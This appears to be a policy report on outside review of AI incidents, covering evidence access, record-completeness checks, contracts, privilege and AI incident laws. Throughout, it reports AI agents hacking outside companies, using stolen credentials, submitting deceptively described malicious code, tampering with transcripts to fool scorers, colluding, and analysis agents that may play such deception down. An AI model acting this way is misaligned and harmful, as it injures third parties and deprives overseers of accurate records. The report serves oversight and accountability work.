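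Barring an individual from reviewing two companies at once seems reasonable, since a reviewer can hardly forget one company's training code while working at the other. Extending the ban to whole organisations would be a mistake, because only an organisation that sees several companies' systems can tell whether a problem is specific to one of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought.

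Long cool-off periods would also shrink an already small pool of qualified reviewers. The Northern California order for patent cases is narrower. It can bar people who have seen an opponent's secret technology from helping to write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends, but it lets them keep working as lawyers and experts. Similarly, a developer could bar reviewers from building models for a rival for a year or two but still let them review the rival's models.

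### Computing power and the chance to re-run

Reviewers with excellent access can still learn little if they lack the computing power to use it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that limited access, information and time make outside evaluations less rigorous. They also note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

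In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens each. If the average was five million, the 1,300 transcripts contained 6.5 billion tokens. An AI model would need about two hours and forty minutes to read them all once at OpenAI's limit for the first visit, 40 million tokens a minute, and about 16 minutes at the third visit's limit of 400 million. Twelve full searches would take more than 32 hours at the lower limit and a little over three at the higher one. The third visit lasted only two days, and even at the higher limit METR did not manage to repeat some of its earlier experiments on the larger set of transcripts.

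The developer may also supply the model that reads the record. METR's analysis agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not notice its analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have detected any lies. Using a rival's model would mean sending OpenAI's secrets to the rival. It might be better to run an openly downloadable model on a disconnected machine in the review room, at least as a check on the main analysis.

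The ability to re-run the model matters most for questions about causes, and here too the answers depend on how many re-runs a reviewer gets. Anthropic's internal research model, for example, backed off from its real target in only 5.5% of re-runs. A reviewer limited to ten re-runs would have a 57% chance of never seeing it back off, and might conclude that it never does. With fifty, the chance of missing it falls to about 6%. A reviewer needs far fewer runs to detect a large difference.

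To answer some questions, reviewers need to change the model as well as run it. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests training a copy on invented documents about a new law, under which hacking outside companies leads to an investigation and possibly the model's deletion, then testing whether the copy still hacks. Reviewers could not do this through an interface that only answers prompts, or in a room where they can only read transcripts.

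Re-running a model that has just attacked someone is also dangerous. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside evaluators. At the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. At the security firm Irregular, a model broke into a real website through a connection left open by mistake. The safest place to re-run a dangerous model is therefore probably a disconnected system on the developer's premises, with the reviewer choosing the experiments.

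### The settings compared

For a serious incident, a developer could combine several of these settings. Reviewers would read transcripts and re-run the model on site, then use a secure remote environment to check details while writing. They would use queries for material that is too private to show them. The ratings below assume that the developer cooperates and that the reviewers have enough time.

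| Setting | Depth of access | Leak risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | High for reading, low for experiments | Low, mainly through memory and notes | Moderate: a room, an escort and travel |
| Developer's devices on site | Potentially the highest, including live systems and re-runs | Low to moderate, since reviewers see more | High: staff time, escorts and computing power |
| Secure remote environment | High for reading and analysis | Moderate, since a reviewer can photograph a screen | High to set up, lower for each further review |
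| Reviewer's own systems | High for whatever the developer sends | Highest, since the developer relies on the reviewer's security | Low for the developer, high for the reviewer |
| Query-only interface | Low: good for counts, poor for motives | Low if the operator tracks combinations of questions | Moderate: preparing the data and checking answers |
| Protected processor | Low to moderate, limited to the agreed program | Low if the code is sound and a neutral party hosts the machine | High: specialist staff and a new program for each kind of question |

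## Testing whether the evidence is complete and unaltered

Even with good access, a reviewer can reach the wrong conclusion if the record leaves out something important, and the developer usually decides what goes into it. An AI agent involved in the incident may also have altered the record before the developer collected it. Reviewers have some good tests for missing material, but alterations are harder to detect.

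A reviewer who runs the test that went wrong doesn't have to rely on the developer's selection of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own hacking exercises on Claude Mythos 5, so it held every transcript. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and they called their review "relatively lightweight". In a 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found the evidence "reasonably complete" because there were few areas where a little more information could have significantly changed its opinion. A reviewer can judge an argument this way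 without being able to tell whether a transcript is missing.

### Transcripts that agents altered

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR counted at least 96 transcripts that agents had altered, about 7% of the total. As far as METR could see, all the alterations were small tests. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the benchmark's automated scorer rather than people. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering, and METR thinks the true share is higher.

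The count of 96 is a minimum because the AI classifier that produced it missed some known cases, including tampering by the agent that started the message board. An earlier search for deception found none of the altered entries.

METR looked for subtler alterations and found none. It argues that tampering good enough to erase its own traces is far beyond the tests it saw, so it would expect to have seen some attempts in between. That argument is reasonable for agents that shared most of their discoveries on a board METR could read. It is weaker for the days after July 13, when agents took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure and may have gained new ways to change records. METR had no transcripts from that takeover.

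Agents also tried to rewrite their past entries, but METR saw none succeed. The log files they could reach were separate from the transcripts METR read, so editing the files did not change the transcripts.

### Tracing messages to their authors

METR tested whether its transcripts were complete by comparing them with the messages on the agents' shared board. If no transcripts were missing, there should be one from the agent that wrote each message. METR drew 100 messages at random from those sent between July 7 and July 13, excluding files, and had an AI agent search for the action that posted each one.

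METR first tried this on its second visit, when it had about 285 transcripts. Of its 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR traced only three to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. The 30% estimate is this result adjusted for missed matches.

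The third visit's much larger set of transcripts gave a very different result:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

(The appendix to METR's report breaks the middle group into counts that add up to seven, for a total of 101, so METR apparently counted one message twice.)

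The middle group helps explain what was missing. Three messages were sent between 30 minutes and about three and a half hours after their senders' transcripts ended, so those transcripts probably stopped too early. Two others came from an agent that had lost its recent activity in a restart and remarked in its reasoning on messages it did not remember sending. METR concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although it had only a bit over 90% of the activity. A separate estimate, based on the timing of restarts, put the loss from restarts at 3 to 4%.

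A reviewer can calculate how much a sample of this size could overlook. If a share p of the messages has no matching transcript, the chance of finding a match for one random message is 1 − p, and the chance of finding matches for all n is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper bound on the missing share:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 100 messages are traced, the upper bound on the share missing is about 3%. If more than that were missing, all 100 would be traced less than one time in twenty. The bound would be 26% with ten messages and 1% with 300.

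One author out of 100 was missing in METR's check, which raises the upper bound on the missing share to about 4.7%. That supports "over 95%" but not "well over". Seven exact actions were missing, which raises the bound to about 13%, so the sample alone can't establish that METR had 90% of the activity. METR's estimates are still the most likely values.

The test can't detect activity that didn't involve the board. OpenAI had chosen the final transcripts by searching for the board's address, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face alone would have been missing from both records, and the result would have been just as good. METR found agents sharing files through outside services, but judged that these channels carried a small minority of the communication. OpenAI also supplied both records. Nothing suggests that it removed an agent from both, but the test would not have detected such a removal.

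Sampling messages rather than agents can also miss gaps in the transcripts of agents that posted little. Suppose the transcripts of 50 agents were missing, and each agent had posted only two messages. A sample of 100 from the roughly 63,000 messages on the board would have only about a 15% chance of including any of their 100 messages.

A failed search doesn't prove that a transcript is missing. OpenAI found twice as many authors as METR among the same 15 messages. On the third visit, METR told its AI agent to try again creatively when a search failed. That makes missed matches less likely, but it may also lead the agent to accept a wrong match, so a person should check a sample of the matches.

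### The incident that Anthropic's first scan missed

On July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

The list of runs was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. It contained a fourth incident, from January, three months before the earliest of the others. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

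The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the exercise prevented it from doing so. It then broke into a stranger's system, gained administrator access and read personal information about one person. Anthropic is less concerned about this case than the other three, largely because the model tried to stop and later tried seven more times.

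Anthropic's wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude read 9.2 million, also covered training and evaluations unrelated to hacking. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it worked. But the same formula, applied to four successes out of four, gives an upper bound of about 53% on the miss rate, so the result doesn't rule out a scan that misses half of all such incidents. Anthropic also already knew about these four when it widened the search, so the scan may have been better suited to finding them than to finding an unfamiliar kind.

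Random sampling would not help much because incidents are so rare. If Anthropic read 300 of the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts and found nothing, it could conclude that fewer than about 1% contained an incident, but that could still be more than four million transcripts. Planting 100 invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the scan found would be more informative. If the scan found all of them, it probably misses at most about 3% of incidents like the planted ones. An outside reviewer should write the invented incidents so that the people who designed the scan don't know what they look like.

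### Other checks

A victim's logs are especially valuable because the developer has no control over them. A reviewer could randomly sample connections from Hugging Face's logs and look for the agent behind each one, which would expose agents that never used the board. This check depends on the victim having kept good logs. METR relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's own timelines for some technical details of the attack.

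Companies whose systems an agent only passed through may have useful records too. In September Anthropic wrote that PyPI had removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about 90 minutes, then corrected the figure the next day to less than an hour. PyPI's log would be the obvious place to check the removal time.

Gaps in a transcript's timestamps can expose missing stretches, but METR had to estimate the time of each action from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website. METR tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and predicting it from others nearby. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off, in a stretch with few known times. The known times tended to cluster, so the typical error is probably larger outside those clusters.

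Around 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Traffic on the board fell too, so the agents probably did stop. A reviewer with only the transcripts might have suspected a logging failure instead. METR suspects that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but does not know why.

A reviewer should also know exactly how the developer selected the data. For the final set, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to July 13 for the board's address, and found 1,074 from its research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could publish that search rule in full, so readers can work out what it would miss. OpenAI's earlier selection used a longer list of signs of intrusion, and METR had to omit some of them from its report because they named companies that nobody had publicly linked to the incident. Letting reviewers run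 the search themselves and change its terms would be better still.

Staff can tell a reviewer about records that nobody thought to hand over. METR used its interviews at OpenAI partly to ask how the company had assembled the data. Several researchers also told METR about message boards that agents set up before the period under review. Asking several people separately which logs exist would make it harder for the company to leave one out, though an employee may not know about it.

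For some periods a reviewer has little besides an attestation, a formal statement for which the developer can be held responsible. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that METR was not missing any critical steps between June 26 and July 6. METR had one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI switched to a new package server, and saw no board messages from the intervening days. It had almost no way to check the claim about critical steps, which also left OpenAI to judge which steps were critical. An attestation that OpenAI had supplied every transcript containing a certain phrase between two dates would be more useful, because a single counterexample would disprove it.

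### Letting AI systems read the record

If METR's transcripts averaged five million tokens, one full-time reader would need more than 150 years to finish them. METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, often with each agent directing others. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. Greenblatt told The Indian Express that no single AI could read all the data, so each might form a mistaken impression and pass it on to the researchers.

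Some of the mistakes were basic. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Wijk said the attackers' private vocabulary, such as "ResetNexus" and "poisoned", often caused errors in the analysis. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

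The searches also missed things. METR's search for agents communicating outside the main board overlooked a channel that a separate search for deleted messages found. False alarms were easier to deal with because there were few enough to read. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten hits, of which METR judged only three to six genuine.

Credulity is harder to correct, because a sympathetic summary can look accurate. When an analysis agent played down the deception in a malicious code submission to Hugging Face, METR asked a second agent to review the case. The second agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the attacker had approval from the other agents on the board. Both reviewers were copies of a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR warned that reading transcripts full of collusion might make an analysis agent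 more likely to collude. A second opinion from the same model is therefore a weak check, although it can catch careless mistakes.

METR checked the analysis by reading many messages and parts of transcripts itself, including some chosen at random. It changed its instructions to the agents when the results were poor, and merged two categories of message after finding that its classifier could not reliably tell them apart. METR included some results in the report, among them the classification of 100 attackers' motives, with a note that nobody had had time to inspect them in detail.

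Anthropic had a similar problem with the AI graders in its own investigation. Its researchers read outputs that the graders had flagged but could not verify all of them. They trust comparisons more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict under every condition. For example, the finding that Claude Opus 4.7 was far less likely to attack when a note forbade access is probably more reliable than the exact attack rate of 69% without the note. However, a grader that accepts a model's statements about itself may make different errors when the model's reasoning changes, so people should read a sample from each condition.

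## The contracts, court rules and laws that govern access

A reviewer who finds a gap in the record can fill it only if someone is willing or obliged to supply the missing evidence. OpenAI could have refused to give METR the extra transcripts that changed its account of the Hugging Face attack, because METR had no right to them. A contract can create such a right. Courts can also order a developer to hand records to someone who is suing it, and a few new laws let officials request some records. But most outside reviews in 2026 relied on contracts or voluntary cooperation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that in November, companies still decided whether to give organisations like METR access.

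### The clauses of a review contract

The most generous agreement after an incident is probably the one Anthropic announced with METR on September 9, 2026, about the four break-ins by its models. Anthropic has described the main terms, and OpenAI has published excerpts from contracts with its own testers, so some of the two companies' clauses can be compared.

Because the scope includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, METR can check whether a model made the same excuses in other work, something it could not do at OpenAI. It can also investigate the fourth incident, which Anthropic had examined only briefly. However, METR may not be able to get records from the outside partner that built all four evaluations. Those records might help explain why the internet connection was open, but a contract between Anthropic and METR can't oblige the partner to hand anything over.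 A developer could avoid this problem by requiring its suppliers, in their contracts, to cooperate with any later review.

The two sides can extend the initial eight weeks by mutual agreement. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but it could still refuse an extension. METR has said that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Reviewers also lose time waiting for data. In the Hugging Face review, METR received the additional transcripts it had requested on a visit twelve days later. A contract could exclude such delays from the review period.

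If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on November 4. The next day METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. METR's *Updates* page also lists two reviews, from October 20 and November 5, of sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In early December METR's home page featured no report on the four break-ins. The page shows only selected work, but leaving that report off would be odd. The two sides may have extended the review, or METR may have been busy, since four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks on the other assessment. A contract could require a short public notice explaining the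 delay whenever a review runs past its planned end.

Employees of AI companies normally promise not to tell outsiders anything confidential, so interviews with them are of little use unless the clause on access to staff releases them from that promise. Anthropic's agreement does this. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research is more restrictive. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but employees with something awkward to say know that the company may be asked to confirm it.

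thezvi reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may discourage other staff from talking. Permission to speak should therefore be in writing and name the reviewer. It should protect employees who make good-faith mistakes about what the review covers, and forbid the company to retaliate against them.

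Even employee-like access has exceptions. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems for continuing risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. These exclusions are understandable for a general assessment. In an incident review, however, excluding customer data would be a serious problem if the model had harmed a customer, and excluding privileged information would keep reviewers from seeing some of the messages that show what managers knew.

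Confidentiality clauses are usually the longest in an access contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts the company uses for testing before a model's release. They define confidential information to include anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business on the job, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement itself. A tester who signed such a contract could not complain publicly about its terms without OpenAI's consent. In the Hugging Face review, however, OpenAI let METR publish the terms.

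Under one of the excerpts, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. A time limit makes sense for incidents, because a two-year-old description of a monitoring system is unlikely to help anyone evade the current one. But the trade secret exception could cover most of what a reviewer would want to publish. The same excerpt lets the tester obey a law or court order to disclose information if the tester tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

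A confidentiality clause should make clear that the reviewer can go to the authorities. US trade secret law already protects an individual who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Reviewers are more likely to rely on that protection if the contract mentions it.

Liability for leaks is harder to settle. Ordinary commercial contracts often cap each side's liability at a multiple of the fees but leave breaches of confidentiality uncapped. METR normally takes no fees from the companies it reviews, so a fee-based cap would be zero, and unlimited liability for a leak could ruin it. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but a leaked training method could be worth far more. A fixed cap that an insurer will cover, with no cap for deliberate leaks, would keep the reviewer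 careful without giving the developer a threat that could silence it.

The reviewer also needs protection. A developer could promise not to sue over honest conclusions, and to cover the reviewer's costs if a company named in the report sues. It should also authorise any testing of live systems in writing. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and a reviewer searching for weaknesses in a monitoring system behaves much like an intruder.

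The Northern California court's model order is a good starting point for rules on returning data. It requires each side to return or destroy the other's confidential material within 60 days of the end of the case and to certify in writing that it has done so. The lawyers may keep copies of court papers and their own work. A reviewer that destroyed all its notes could not answer a challenge to its report a year later, so it might be better to deposit them, encrypted, with the custodian of the original record.

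Disputes over access need a faster procedure than a lawsuit or ordinary arbitration, because a developer that withholds data for six months has probably got what it wanted, whatever the arbitrator decides. Since the 1990s, British law has let either party to most building contracts take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both sides must comply at once, but can reopen the question later in court or arbitration. A review contract could similarly name a technically competent neutral person in advance and allow five days to decide whether a set of transcripts is within scope.

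### What a court can order

A reviewer working under a contract has agreed to the developer's limits, but someone suing the developer has made no such agreement and can use discovery. In this stage of a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The ChatGPT logs dispute shows how much a court can order a company to produce over its objections.

Judges make this tolerable for companies by issuing protective orders like the one in that case. The Northern California order has two main tiers. Material marked "confidential" may go to the opposing company's lawyers and to its employees who need it for the case and have signed an undertaking. Material marked "attorneys' eyes only" may go to the opponent's outside lawyers, approved experts and the court, but not to its executives or engineers. Source code can have a third tier, which uses the locked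 room already described.

Under the upper tier, a lawyer may learn from an opponent's documents that the client's case is weak and be unable to tell the client why. Companies also tend to overuse this tier, since marking a document takes little effort. The Northern California order therefore prohibits indiscriminate marking, and if the other side challenges a mark, the party that wants secrecy has to persuade the judge. In a voluntary review, a reviewer who objects to a restriction usually has to persuade the developer to lift it.

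When a company in a lawsuit withholds an entire document, usually by claiming a legal privilege, it must list the document and describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim. If the two sides still disagree, the judge can read the document in private (inspection in camera) and decide whether the other side gets it. This approach would transfer easily to incident review, where a neutral person could read the redacted text and tell the reviewer whether the stated reason for the redaction was true, without revealing the text.

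Judges have limited time and may not understand the material, so private inspection by a judge works better for fifty emails than for 1,300 long transcripts. For technical questions, a federal judge can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert tells both sides what they found, either side can question the expert under oath, and the judge decides how to divide the fee. In Oracle's copyright suit against Google, the judge appointed an economist, James Kearl, to give an independent view on damages. An expert on AI agents could play a similar role in a dispute about why a model did something. But major lawsuits take years, so the parties might wait a long time for the answer.

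### Privilege

Two US rules can keep an account of an incident from an opposing party. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer that are made to obtain legal advice. The work-product rule protects material that a party or its representatives prepare because of expected litigation. A court can sometimes order disclosure of work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and no reasonable alternative.

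Legal privilege does not protect the underlying facts. An engineer who saw a monitoring alert can't refuse to say so under oath just because they also told the company's lawyer. A transcript that a system stored automatically does not become privileged when somebody emails it to the legal department. Privilege matters most for explanations, such as an internal report on why the alert did not lead anyone to stop the test.

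The best-known ruling on such reports concerns the bank Capital One, from which a hacker obtained data on about 100 million Americans in 2019. The bank had kept the security firm Mandiant on retainer since 2015, and in January 2019 had agreed to buy 285 hours of its help with incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work on much the same terms, except that Mandiant would now report to the lawyers. Mandiant sent its report to the law firm, which passed it to the bank. The bank gave it to its board, about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

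Customers suing Capital One asked for the report. In May 2020 Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order in June. Anderson ruled this way because he concluded that the bank would have commissioned a substantially similar report without any prospect of litigation. The earlier contract was strong evidence for this, as was the bank's initial payment from a budget for critical business expenses rather than legal ones. The report's wide circulation also suggested that the bank wanted it for business and regulatory purposes.

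The judges held that the work-product rule had never covered the report, although people sometimes describe the ruling as one in which a company lost protection by sharing it. Sharing can, however, forfeit a protection that does exist. Giving a privileged communication to an outsider usually ends attorney-client privilege, while work-product protection normally survives unless the recipient is an opponent or likely to pass the material to one. Most federal appeals courts also refuse to let a company show a privileged document to a regulator and then withhold it from private plaintiffs.

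After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target ran two investigations. One Verizon team worked out what had happened for the payment card companies, and a separate Verizon team helped Target's lawyers prepare for lawsuits. In 2015 a federal magistrate judge in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the second team's work, partly because the plaintiffs could get the facts from the first investigation.

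Target's approach suits AI incidents quite well. Investigators, including any outside reviewer, would do all their factual work on the assumption that a court may read it, and the lawyers would work separately. An independent review probably can't be privileged, because it is meant to inform the public rather than advise the company. Anyone suing OpenAI is therefore likely to seek METR's private report to the company.

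Legal privilege gives even a cooperative developer a reason to withhold information from its reviewer. If Anthropic showed METR a lawyer's memo about the PyPI incident, a plaintiff could argue that Anthropic had given up the privilege. The danger for reviewers is that companies will copy lawyers into ordinary safety discussions so that the whole exchange looks privileged. A reviewer could ask for the kind of list that courts require, with the date, participants and general subject of each withheld message.

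Since 2006, Congress has let banks give privileged material to federal banking agencies without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar law for AI incident reviewers would not take away anything plaintiffs have now. It would have to define who counts as a reviewer, or companies could use friendly consultants to hide documents.

### Keeping safety records out of court

Some laws protect safety records that plaintiffs could otherwise obtain. The usual reason is that people won't describe their own mistakes honestly if a court may use the description against them.

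Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports and analyses of mistakes to a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by the Department of Health and Human Services. The organisation looks for patterns across many hospitals and advises them. Courts generally can't order anyone to produce this material and can't admit it as evidence, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals it may have to pay a penalty. A judge who has inspected the material in private can allow its use in a criminal case if it contains evidence of a crime, is relevant and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

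The act does not protect the patient's medical record, billing information or other original records. A family can still find out which drug a nurse gave and when, but not what the nurse wrote afterwards for the safety organisation.

In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which took its present form in October 2023, protects what people tell its investigators. Its "safe space" covers most of what investigators collect, including interviews, and disclosing this material without authority is a crime. Anyone who wants it can apply to the High Court, which must weigh the interests of justice against the risk that disclosure will deter people from talking to investigators and harm safety. The body's published reports do not assign blame, and courts generally can't use them to decide liability.

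The English investigators can also enter premises, seize documents and require people to answer questions. Hospital staff therefore have to cooperate in exchange for the confidentiality of the safe space, whereas OpenAI got a good deal of confidentiality in July without any obligation to cooperate.

The charity Action against Medical Accidents, which supports injured patients, opposed the English safe space. Its concern is serious because the most candid explanation of a death may be in a file that the family cannot see, while the hospital's staff know what they told investigators. A family might also be unable to show that a witness told investigators one thing and a court another.

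Defenders of confidentiality reply that families keep their right to the original records, and that English hospitals have also had a legal duty of candour since 2014, which requires them to tell patients about serious safety incidents and apologise. They also argue that many of the confidential statements would not exist without protection, so families lose less than it seems. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the statements that people would have withheld. In 2019 HHS's inspector general found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation and that nearly all of those found it valuable. These findings are evidence that hospitals like the arrangement, but they don't show whether it makes patients safer.

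The boundary between original records and protected ones is also open to abuse. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see hospitals' records of mistakes. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that hospitals could not withhold these records by sending them to a patient safety organisation. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the region interpreted the act more favourably to hospitals, and allowed one to keep its analyses privileged even though it also used them for other purposes.

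For AI incidents, a sensible law would protect what employees tell a reviewer but not transcripts, logs or messages from the time of the incident. It should also require telling the people harmed, who may have no other way of finding out. Without that requirement, confidentiality would mostly benefit developers.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Covered developers must publish safety documents, such as reports on new models. They may redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and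 developers must keep the unredacted information for five years.

These rules are better than anything METR could insist on in July, but they apply only to documents the act requires a developer to publish. A developer that removes a paragraph from a safety report must keep that paragraph, but the act doesn't require it to keep the transcripts the paragraph was based on or the records of an incident it never wrote about.

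SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of critical incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
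- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

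Anthropic's four break-ins injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three categories would not cover them. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to the fourth category, because OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a scorer and ExploitGym was a test of hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could still argue that catastrophic risk had not materially increased. An AI system can therefore break into several companies without its developer being clearly required to tell the state.

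Incident reports filed under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will instead publish an anonymised annual summary. The act doesn't give the office power to demand a developer's records or send investigators. The attorney general enforces the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and can use a general power to subpoena documents or testimony.

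New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general see a developer's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required, and would have made developers keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the act much closer to California's. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The department has long examined banks, so the office could become a more demanding regulator than California's, depending on its rules and staffing.

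Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. They must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first. Unlike the American laws, the article also requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to inform a regulator before rebuilding its research cluster.

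These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for most systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products the EU already regulates. Article 73 depends on the same definition of high risk, so it will have little practical effect until those dates.

General-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT come under a separate part of the act, which has applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days and requires them to keep the documentation for at least five years. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself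 or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. None of the other laws comes as close to providing for an outside reviewer. But the act mainly covers models placed on the EU market, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2025, requires officials and anyone working with them to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. The deletion rule protects developers, but an authority that deletes data too soon could destroy the evidence for its own decision.

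| Rules | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who can demand records or investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | The attorney general, through general subpoena powers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | The attorney general, and the new office to the extent its rules allow |
| EU, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | 2 to 15 days | National authorities, which can demand documents, training data and sometimes source code, and inspect premises |
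| EU, most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The Commission, which can also appoint outside experts to evaluate the model |

Most of these rules apply to regulators rather than independent reviewers. Mother Jones reported that state laws on independent auditing are beginning to change that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) refers to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. This kind of pledge leaves the company to set the terms of access.

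### The bills in Congress and the California lawsuit

Federal law could give reviewers a firmer right of access, but Congress has been slow. Suhas Subramanyam, the congressman who complained that incident reporting was voluntary, is a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, according to The Indian Express. That act and the AI Kill Switch Act were both still bills at the time of the newspaper's article, which followed METR's report. In November, Mother Jones still described federal requirements for independent audits as a matter of "congressional wrangling".

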